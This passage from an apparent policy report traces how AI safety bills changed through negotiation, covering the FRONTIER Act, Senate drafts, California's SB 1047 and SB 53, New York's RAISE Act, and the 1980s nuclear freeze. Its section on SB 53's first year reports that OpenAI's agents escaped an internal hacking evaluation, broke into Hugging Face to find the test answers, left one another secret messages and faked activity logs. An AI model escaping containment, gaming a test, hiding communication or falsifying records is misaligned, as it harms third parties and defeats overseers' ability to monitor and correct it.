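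Sponsors can also seek votes for an AI bill by adding measures on other subjects. In July 2026, President Trump reportedly met Senate Republicans who were trying to pass a large AI package that included the Kids Online Safety Act (Duball 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*). A senator with little interest in AI might have voted for the package to protect children. But a larger package also gives legislators more to argue about, and Duball counted only 33 working days that the two chambers still shared that year.

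### The Obernolte–Trahan draft and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the most detailed of these trades in June 2026. Their 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. It defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, but could still have regulated how people used the models. These terms come from Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also covered independent verification and whistleblower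 protection, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Few of the interested groups liked the bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* found opposition from industry, civil society and labour, but still considered it the best chance yet for significant federal action. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing minimum standards into a maximum. His group had already begun an advertising campaign against it in Trahan's home state. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favourable. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), he considered the bill the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it displaced so many state laws, and he wanted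 Congress to fix it.

Carson and Bullock both compared the draft with a status quo that already included state laws. California, New York and Illinois had passed rules on frontier safety, which would continue to apply if Congress did nothing. An observer who counted only the new federal duties would have started from the wrong status quo.

The sponsors had released a draft precisely so that people could object to it, and in July they introduced a revised and narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out its duties in tiers, for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations:

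- All of them would publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents.
- "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish a risk plan and undergo an annual audit.
- "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also hire a government-licensed organisation to assess continuously whether their precautions were adequate.

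The new test for a large developer was stricter for some companies and more lenient for others. A start-up that had spent $2 billion on AI and earned $100 million would have been exempt from the June requirements for large developers but subject to the July ones. A company with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in AI spending would have been subject to the June requirements but not the July ones.

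Preemption also became narrower but longer-lasting. The June draft covered every state law that specifically regulated AI development, but for only three years. The FRONTIER Act covered only state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, but had no end date. Whether this was a concession to the states depends on how many other development laws they would have passed in those three years, and how much they would have wanted to change their safety rules afterward. The summary is also unclear about existing laws, because it describes a bar on "new" obligations but lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among its targets.

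In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI welcomed some of the changes but raised several objections. Preemption would begin immediately, while the market for independent assessors would take years to develop, so for a time there might be neither state rules nor working federal oversight. Whistleblowers would have no route for reporting violations. Developers would also decide for themselves whether a dangerous model's benefits justified its release. The bill's standard for adequate precautions is open to this last objection because it requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

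The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a smaller weakness. A Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them. The official would have to consider advances in training efficiency, but if these let dangerous models fall below the computing threshold, only Congress could lower it.

The emergency power is the part closest to a pause. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented a present or impending catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. ARI credited the sponsors for this. But the Secretary would have to justify each order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and no other federal official could restrict a frontier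 model on the same grounds.

Supporters of a pause want training to stop before anyone can show that a particular model is dangerous, because they doubt that officials will recognise the danger in time. The emergency power would work only after officials had recognised it. The FRONTIER Act is not a diluted pause, though, because its sponsors never wanted one. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan promised to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". Pause advocates who accepted the Act as a substitute for their own bill would be accepting a different purpose.

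Another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, gave the pivot's importance as his reason for supporting an imperfect text: Congress needed something that "can actually pass".

### The Senate proposals

In the Senate, the majority leader, John Thune, negotiated a separate bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would have created a duty of care requiring developers to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. The government could have blocked the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could have challenged those decisions in court. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws. Reuters obtained these terms from aides and others close to the talks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The senators had not published the text by 14 September.

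The negotiators still disagreed about who would test the models and how much power the government should have. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz described the subject as catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", which leaves out models that escape human control without building a weapon. A narrow definition of the risk would have narrowed the duty of care and perhaps the power to block models. If preemption had stayed broad, states would have given up the same laws for less federal protection.

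Sources on Capitol Hill told Semafor that this was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027 (Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). This fits the model, because the bill needed the consent of two of its own proposers. Thune controlled the Senate's agenda, and Cruz chaired the committee that would consider the bill. Their power over the calendar will pass to Democrats in January. Democrats may then be less willing to accept preemption in exchange for federal rules, although they will still need some Republican votes.

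Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, offered developers much less. Their 2025 bill would establish a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI systems. In September 2026 they asked congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Solender describes this as part of a brief revival of bipartisanship after AI company employees warned of existential risks, but it did not win over Johnson or President Trump. Having a sponsor from each party doesn't help a bill much if the pivotal politicians are other people.

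John Kennedy, another Republican senator, planned a simpler measure that would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). A company that can already switch off its own models would have to change little. The measure would also do little to slow development, since a developer could train a model of any size as long as the mechanism existed. Senators from both parties expected no progress on any of the bills. Mark Warner, a Democrat, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

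None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Even if all these bills lapse with this Congress, the next drafts can start from the terms both parties had already accepted.

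### How AI companies influence the text

Companies can affect every part of the bargaining model. They can raise q with voluntary commitments, lobby the pivot to lower p, or try to become the proposer. Anthropic tried to become the proposer in October 2026, when it circulated its own draft bill among a few congressional offices. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) compares the draft's reception with that of the FRONTIER Act, which safety advocates considered stronger.

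The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both used thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to stop, and the developer could then appeal. Anthropic's draft would have required the department to ask a federal court to block the model, and would have allowed this only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The difference matters most during the days or weeks before a judge decides. The draft would also have preempted California's frontier safety law. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law. Anthropic responded that it would update the preemption language and reconsider the risk thresholds.

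The public saw this draft only because Politico obtained a copy. Most such influence is harder to observe. Gold reports that AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune text before it was published, so when a bill appears, outsiders cannot tell which provisions the companies have already changed.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider at all. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others. These are informed opinions from a small group, and they predate all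 the bills of 2026. They suggest that comparing amendments alone will miss the most common kind of influence, agenda-setting, because it happens before there is a bill to amend.

Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, worked from news coverage instead. They listed 27 ways companies can capture regulation, hand-coded 100 news articles for them, and counted 249 instances. Attempts to shape the terms of public debate were among the most common, often with the argument that regulation stifles innovation. The count misses private meetings that nobody reported, and it doesn't show whether the lobbying it includes worked.

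A much larger study of American lobbying gives some reason to doubt that. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for four years. The side with more money won only slightly more often, and on most issues policy didn't change. This is limited comfort for supporters of a pause, because their opponents are defending the status quo and win whenever policy stays the same.

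Some of the changes companies seek also improve a bill, because companies know things that legislators don't, such as how they count computing operations, which tests they can run before a release, and which definitions would accidentally cover a weather model. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbying often works as a subsidy, in which lobbyists supply information and labour to legislators who already agree with them. A sponsor with two overworked aides may need that help to write a workable law.

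The history of the FRONTIER Act supports part of this argument. Scott Peters, one of its sponsors, said that outside comments on the June draft had produced a better bill. He thanked researchers, experts and civil society advocates but didn't mention companies. The omission may only be tact, but his statement shows that a sponsor can get technical advice from people the law wouldn't regulate.

The July text still contained mistakes. Some cross-references point to "subsection (l)" of a section that has numbered paragraphs instead of lettered subsections. A court could probably work out that the drafters meant paragraph 12, which defines a frontier model. The definition of "affiliate" might cause more trouble. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary" and, read literally, misses a parent company that owns a developer directly. To determine which duties apply, the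 bill adds affiliates' revenue and spending to the developer's own, so a developer with a rich parent company could argue that the parent's money doesn't count.

A company's lawyer would probably notice both mistakes on a first reading. The company would have no reason to hide the wrong cross-reference, but it might well keep quiet about the gap in the definition if it benefited from it. A competitor without a rich parent company would have a strong reason to point the gap out. Sponsors are more likely to hear about both mistakes if they show the draft to several companies with conflicting interests and to engineers who work for none of them.

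## Checking what each amendment does to the proposal

Negotiation produces a series of dated versions of a bill, and tracing what happened to a proposal means comparing them. It works better to go through them duty by duty than to read a markup of every added and deleted word. A long deletion may only tidy the wording, while four words added to a definition can nullify a duty twenty pages later.

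### Comparing two versions

A reader can check an amendment by first listing everything the earlier version would make somebody do or stop doing, and then answering six questions about each duty, once for each version.

- Whom does it bind?
- What triggers it? A duty may apply all the time, or only before a release, after an accident, or once a model shows some ability.
- What standard applies? "Prevent", "take reasonable care to prevent" and "describe how you prevent" demand very different amounts of work.
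- Who checks? It can be an agency, an outside auditor, a court, or the company itself.
- What does a breach cost? The useful comparison is with what the company would save by breaking the rule.
- When does it start?

Duties that appear only in the later version also need rows, or the comparison will record only losses. Some kinds of change come up often, and the table illustrates them with invented amendments to a pause bill.

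| Operation | Question it affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a threshold | Whom it binds | Data centres above 20 megawatts become those above 200 |
| Narrowing a definition | What triggers it | "Training" comes to mean only a model's first training run |
| Adding an exemption | Whom it binds | Military contractors may carry on |
| Turning a duty to act into a duty to disclose | Standard | "Stop training" becomes "publish your plan for when you would stop" |
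| Removing outside checks | Who checks | Developers certify their own compliance |
| Cutting penalties | Cost of a breach | A share of the training cost becomes a fixed fine |
| Delaying | Start | The pause begins in two years instead of 90 days |
| Barring local rules | None of the six | Cities lose the power to refuse a data centre |

The last operation removes duties in other laws while leaving the bill's own duties unchanged, so the reader also has to check which other laws the bill overrides.

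California's two frontier AI bills are the best material for practising checking amendments, because the same legislator introduced both in two years and the legislature's committees published detailed analyses of each.

### SB 1047 in 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The March version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or likely to perform about as well as those. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), it would have required developers to decide before training whether they could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as the ability to help someone create a weapon that causes mass casualties, and to certify their answer under penalty of perjury. Those that couldn't rule it out would have had to adopt a list of safeguards and hold off training while an unreasonable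 risk of catastrophe remained.

That last duty was a small conditional pause that applied to one model at a time, had no fixed length, and left the decision to the company it restrained. It was gone by June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2024) list of what developers would have to do before training did not include waiting. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), prohibited the use or release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers could still train and evaluate such a model, though they had to take reasonable care to avoid producing one. For a supporter of a pause, the loss of the bar on training was the most important change in the bill's history, and a comparison that started from the summer version would miss it.

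Other changes made by June weakened the bill in some ways and strengthened it in others. The bill now covered only models whose training used more than $100 million of computing, and it no longer included the alternative test based on performance. But the committee also removed an exemption that had spared developers most duties if they could rule out dangerous capabilities, and it added audits by outside firms.

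LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions of SB 1047 between 5 June and 22 August alone. The best guide to the August changes is Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors and had a strong incentive to present the changes as harmless, but his list matches the final text.

| | June 2024 | Final text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
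| Standard for the safety protocol | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care | Probably weaker |
| Civil penalties | Possible without harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Weaker |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Existing Government Operations Agency | Weaker |
| Safety protocols | Sent to the Division | Published with redactions; Attorney General can see the full text | Stronger |
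| Outside audits | From 2028, a certificate needed before use or release | From 2026, once a year | Mixed |

The audit row shows why each duty needs all six questions. The amendments would have started audits two years sooner, but they also removed the requirement that a developer get an auditor's certificate before releasing a model. Calvin's list also includes repairs that are easy to overlook. The bill had excluded harms that a model caused by passing on publicly available information. The August version excluded them only if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the information, so harm from a model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon would still have counted.

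The change from "reasonable assurance" in the June wording to "reasonable care" in the final August wording drew a lot of attention. Suppose a developer runs every test a competent laboratory would, and the tests miss a dangerous ability. The June wording required the safety protocol to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a dangerous model, so a court could have asked whether anybody could justifiably be that confident. Under the August wording, the court would have asked whether the developer had behaved sensibly, which it had. Mowshowitz stresses in *Guide to SB 1047* that the reasonable care standard doesn't require anybody to prove anything or prevent every harm. If nobody yet knows how to give reasonable assurance about a very capable model, the June wording might have stopped some models altogether, while the August wording would have let them go ahead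 with the precautions customary at the time.

California law already made people responsible for injuries they caused through lack of ordinary care. The bill would mainly have added someone to enforce that duty before an injury. The Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty only if a violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. But the final text lists court orders and damages separately, without that condition, so the state could have acted before a disaster. Calvin notes that California courts grant such orders only against a threat of irreparable injury, which is a high bar but can be met before anyone is hurt.

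The penalties were large. A first violation could have cost up to 10% of the price of the computing used to train the model, and later ones up to 30%. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the maximum would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one.

### The veto and the working group

Both chambers passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Eight of California's members of Congress had written to him calling the risks "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted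 rules based on more evidence.

Newsom's first objection was a poor guide to what he would sign. The $100 million test had kept start-ups out of the bill, and in his veto message he objected to the resulting focus on expensive models. Yet the law he signed a year later applies its main duties to even fewer companies. A sponsor who had taken the objection literally would have proposed a new bill covering smaller models, which would have drawn more opposition and quite possibly a second veto.

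Newsom then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Their June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose how they manage risks and report serious incidents, and that outsiders be able to verify what the companies say. It endorsed no particular bill. Three weeks later Wiener expanded a smaller bill of his, SB 53, to follow these recommendations (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

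### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The next table compares the two bills in their final forms. The right-hand column relies on the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations; full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
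| Managing danger | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Write, publish and follow a safety framework |
| Dangerous models | No use or release if the risk is unreasonable | No bar; publish a summary of the risk assessment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut its models down | No requirement |
| Outside check | Annual audit from 2026 | Disclose how far third parties took part |
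| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | $1 million per violation |

Most of these changes replace duties to act with duties to disclose. The committee wrote that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. A company could meet that requirement by candidly describing weak precautions.

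SB 53 is a little stronger than a pure disclosure rule, because a large developer has to comply with the framework it publishes. If a company's framework promised to stop training once a model could design a biological weapon, California could in principle hold the company to it. But the company can drop that promise by rewriting the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In July 2026 KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines.

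In some respects SB 53 goes further than its predecessor. Its penalties are small, but they don't depend on harm, so a company can be fined just for failing to publish its framework. Large developers must also send the state summaries, every three months by default, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers must also report some cases in which a model deceives them. Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* calls this last duty a world first and confirms that SB 53 created no new liability for harms.

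SB 1047 was meant to prevent catastrophes, while SB 53 is meant to find out how companies try to prevent them. Judged by the first bill's purpose, this change is drift from intent as well as dilution, though SB 53 is roughly what the working group's report recommended.

### What SB 53 lost between July and September 2025

SB 53 also had a stronger early version, and its losses on the way to the governor are a separate matter from its distance to SB 1047. The baseline here is the July text with the changes that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed that month. By the committee's own account in September, later amendments narrowed the bill in several significant ways "to address opposition concerns". They:

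- dropped the annual outside audits that would have started in 2030;
- raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- took away the Attorney General's power to update by regulation which developers the law covers, leaving a state department to send the legislature recommendations;
- left contractors out of the whistleblower protections;
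- made assessments of internally used models confidential, where July's text would have published them;
- excused false statements made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances;
- barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

The list is unusually frank for an official document, but it doesn't give the size of each change, and in one case it obscures the direction. Under the July text, a developer below the $100 million revenue threshold had no duties. The September text added a lower tier that requires every developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue, to publish a short report on each new model, report serious incidents and respect whistleblower protections. Among three hypothetical companies that have each trained a frontier model, one with $2 billion in revenue has the full duties under both texts, one with $300 million loses most of its duties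 in September, and one with $50 million gains some. Companies of the last kind exist, since a well-funded laboratory can train a very large model before it has much to sell.

Another change that strengthened the bill isn't on the list. In July a catastrophic risk meant one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, and by September that threshold had been lowered to 50.

The whistleblower provisions shrank by more than the list suggests. Besides removing contractors, the amendments limited the new protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In July the committee had described protection for any employee of a large developer. An engineer who works on chips and sees evidence of a cover-up would therefore have lost the new protection. The danger also had to be "specific and substantial", where previously a catastrophic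 risk was enough. Winshell (2025) criticised these late changes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations of the law, including the engineer, but it is less useful when the dangerous conduct is legal, as much of it will be under a disclosure statute.

The definition of a reportable incident changed by only a few phrases.

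| Type of incident | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Always | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Always | Always |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, bodily injury or damage to money or property | If it causes death or bodily injury |
| Model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to elicit this | Always | Only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

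The change in the first row is the strangest. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's best model, the theft itself would very probably not injure anybody. The July text would have required the company to report the theft to the state within 15 days. Under the September text, the company does not have to report it until it has led to an injury, when the warning has lost most of its value.

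These amendments are dated 5 September. The committee held its hearing on the 11th and noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The Assembly passed the bill the next day by 45 votes to 7 (California Legislature, 2025), so organisations had a week to find the new wording and object to it.

### New York's RAISE Act

In New York, even the text that the governor signed was not the final version. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. In an accompanying memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and that legislators had agreed to change it. Hochul signed the follow-up bill, known in New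 York as a chapter amendment, on 27 March 2026.

The law Hochul signed in December therefore still defined the companies it covered by how much they spent on computing, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) points out. Several accounts published that month described the agreed changes as if they were already law. Andrews, for example, wrote in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the text Hochul approved had scaled back the duties on developers. That was true of the deal, but a comparison of the June text with the one signed in December shows that the spending thresholds had not changed. The amendments that weakened the law came three months after she signed it.

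The amendment replaced the test based on computing with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and delayed enforcement until January 2027. The June bill would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law instead relies on transparency, as California's does.

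New York's law nevertheless has some provisions that California's lacks. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). New York's Department of Financial Services also received broad power to write and enforce rules, so it may be able to fill gaps that California could close only with a new statute.

Harmonising the two laws also left New York and Illinois with exactly the same definition of a critical safety incident as California. The phrases California added in September 2025 now limit what developers must report in all three states. Legislators in New York and Illinois adopted this narrowing without having bargained over it.

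### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its results are hard to assess, partly because, under the law, incident reports and the summaries on internal models go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services in confidence. The office's first anonymised annual report is due on 1 January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

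The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 was the law's first big public test. The agents had escaped from an internal evaluation of their hacking ability and were looking for the answers to it. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told the same hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, five days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

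Arnold and Llerena (2026) had worked through the definition in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, and reached a more cautious conclusion. Three of the four types of incident require actual harm on a scale that hadn't occurred, which leaves deception. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing something else, so KQED went too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest requirement to meet would be that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. They also didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. A report by the research organisation METR, which came out after the official had spoken and which Mission Local summarises, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked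 parts of their activity logs.

The answer would probably have been different under the July 2025 wording. It covered loss of control that damaged property, and a break-in that a company has to investigate and repair arguably damages property. It also covered deception without requiring a link to catastrophic risk. Either phrase might have required OpenAI to report, but the September amendments removed the first and qualified the second.

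Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack too. The vetoed text partly supports him. It would have made an incident reportable if a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested, or if a developer's controls failed critically, and it didn't require an injury. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million or comparably grave harm. OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether the attack met that test as well, though with a weaker case than they have under SB 53.

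Dropping SB 53's audits made no difference in 2026, because they would not have begun until 2030. SB 1047 would have required an independent audit every year from 2026, so an auditor might have examined OpenAI's containment before or soon after the attack. Instead, OpenAI voluntarily let METR and Redwood Research, another research group, examine 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities weeks earlier. The investigators agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked.

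Even a mandatory report under SB 53 would have had to include only the date, the reason the event qualified, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. The state could have learned of the attack without learning how the agents got out.

The governor's office answered critics by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but the September amendments had made updating harder, because only the legislature can now change the law's thresholds. OpenAI, which once opposed the law, has since asked California to toughen it (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). On 7 December 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, thinks would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been.

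### A bill emptied of force, or a workable law

As soon as Newsom had signed SB 53, Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, took the harsher view that the legislature had traded away safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The committee's remark about opposition concerns fits this view but doesn't show which company obtained which cut. Wider studies of industry influence have the same problem. The events of 2026 strengthened the case, because the law was intended to inform the state of dangerous incidents but produced no mandatory report of the most prominent one so far. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by very roughly two years.

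People who defend SB 53 compare it with having no law, which was the outcome of SB 1047. Wiener told KQED in July 2026 that he had worked hard with the governor on a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". By September he was telling Mission Local that critics of the first bill had been wrong. The two positions are compatible, although he was also running for Congress. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and credits it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. It also recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The report's assessment is well informed but not detached, because one co-author, Cuéllar, helped lead the working group behind the law.

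In one sense, the failure of SB 1047 made SB 53 possible. Newsom set up the working group after his veto, and its report gave Wiener a text that the governor could hardly dismiss as uninformed. But if Newsom had signed SB 1047, California would have had audits and a broader reporting duty in 2026, and little need for SB 53. The failure was useful only if he would have refused to sign SB 1047 in any case.

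The defence of SB 53 as the best bill available is also weaker for some provisions than for others. Newsom might well have vetoed a bill with audits and $10 million penalties, though nobody outside the talks can know. It is harder to believe that he would have vetoed one that required developers to send a short confidential statement when somebody stole their model. That duty would have been a small burden on the companies, and it would have given the state evidence about the risks, which was SB 53's remaining purpose once it no longer tried to prevent harm directly. A sponsor in Wiener's position could have given up the audits and fought for the July definition of an incident.

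## The nuclear freeze of 1980 to 1984: a pause proposal followed from start to finish

The nuclear freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Unlike the AI bills, it is over, and historians have its drafts, its vote records and many of the White House memos about it. They have argued for decades about what it achieved.

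### Forsberg's proposal

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, spoke to peace groups that already wanted the United States to halt its own production of nuclear weapons. She told them that if they asked both superpowers to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the speech set off a new movement. Forsberg's four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* came out in April 1980.

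Her purpose was partly military. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* (1985) explains that she feared the next generation of "counterforce" weapons, which would be accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles before launch. A government that expects such an attack has a reason to fire first in a crisis. She also wanted a demand that ordinary people could take up. It "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people", she said in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*.

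The freeze also had to be complete for a technical reason. In *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, Forsberg argued that a halt to all production, testing and deployment would be easier to verify by satellite and on-site inspection than a partial one, which would require inspectors to tell permitted missiles from forbidden ones. She would still have allowed a country to replace a worn-out missile with another of the same type.

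The campaign never adopted an authoritative, detailed text, and its supporters wanted different things from it. Some people who had worked on earlier arms treaties doubted that anyone could negotiate a complete freeze quickly, but endorsed the idea because it would press President Ronald Reagan to resume arms talks. They would have considered resumed talks a success even without a freeze.

Activists in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980, sooner than the movement's leaders wanted, and won in 59 of 62 towns. Most of the towns that voted for Reagan also voted for the freeze. In June 1982 nearly a million people attended a rally in New York.

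### Two resolutions with the same word

The freeze proposal's own sponsors in the Senate diluted it before any opponent could offer an amendment. Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution on 10 March 1982. Forsberg had written that the two countries should adopt a freeze, but the senators wrote that the countries should "decide when and how to achieve" one, and then pursue major reductions. Their resolution would have expressed Congress's opinion without the force of law.

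Three weeks later Henry Jackson, a Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican, introduced a rival resolution calling for a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced" levels of weapons. Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* reported that the White House had helped draft it, and that it would not restrain new weapons until both sides had agreed to reduce to equal levels. Reagan endorsed it at once. It had 61 sponsors in the Senate, while the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution had 20 supporters.

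The two camps disagreed about who was ahead. The United States had more warheads, and the Soviet Union had more launchers and heavier missiles. People who thought these advantages roughly cancelled out wanted a freeze. Reagan thought the Soviet Union was ahead, and that a freeze would therefore make its lead permanent and leave it no reason to bargain. By the end of the year, Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) observed in *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, that the freeze itself had become less of an issue than whether it should come before or after reductions.

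That sequence would determine which weapons the two countries built. Suppose they could agree on a freeze in one year but needed another five to agree on reductions. Under the Kennedy–Hatfield sequence, neither would add new missiles during those five years. Under the Jackson–Warner sequence, both could keep building, and if the talks on reductions failed, the freeze would never begin. The United States could meanwhile deploy the MX, a large and accurate new missile, and the Pershing II, a shorter-range missile meant for Europe. Forsberg wanted the freeze to stop weapons like these, so Jackson–Warner was drift from intent, even though it still used her word "freeze".

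Jackson had a serious argument for his version. The Soviet Union already had intermediate-range missiles aimed at Western Europe and NATO had not yet deployed its own, so he thought an immediate freeze would leave Europe exposed.

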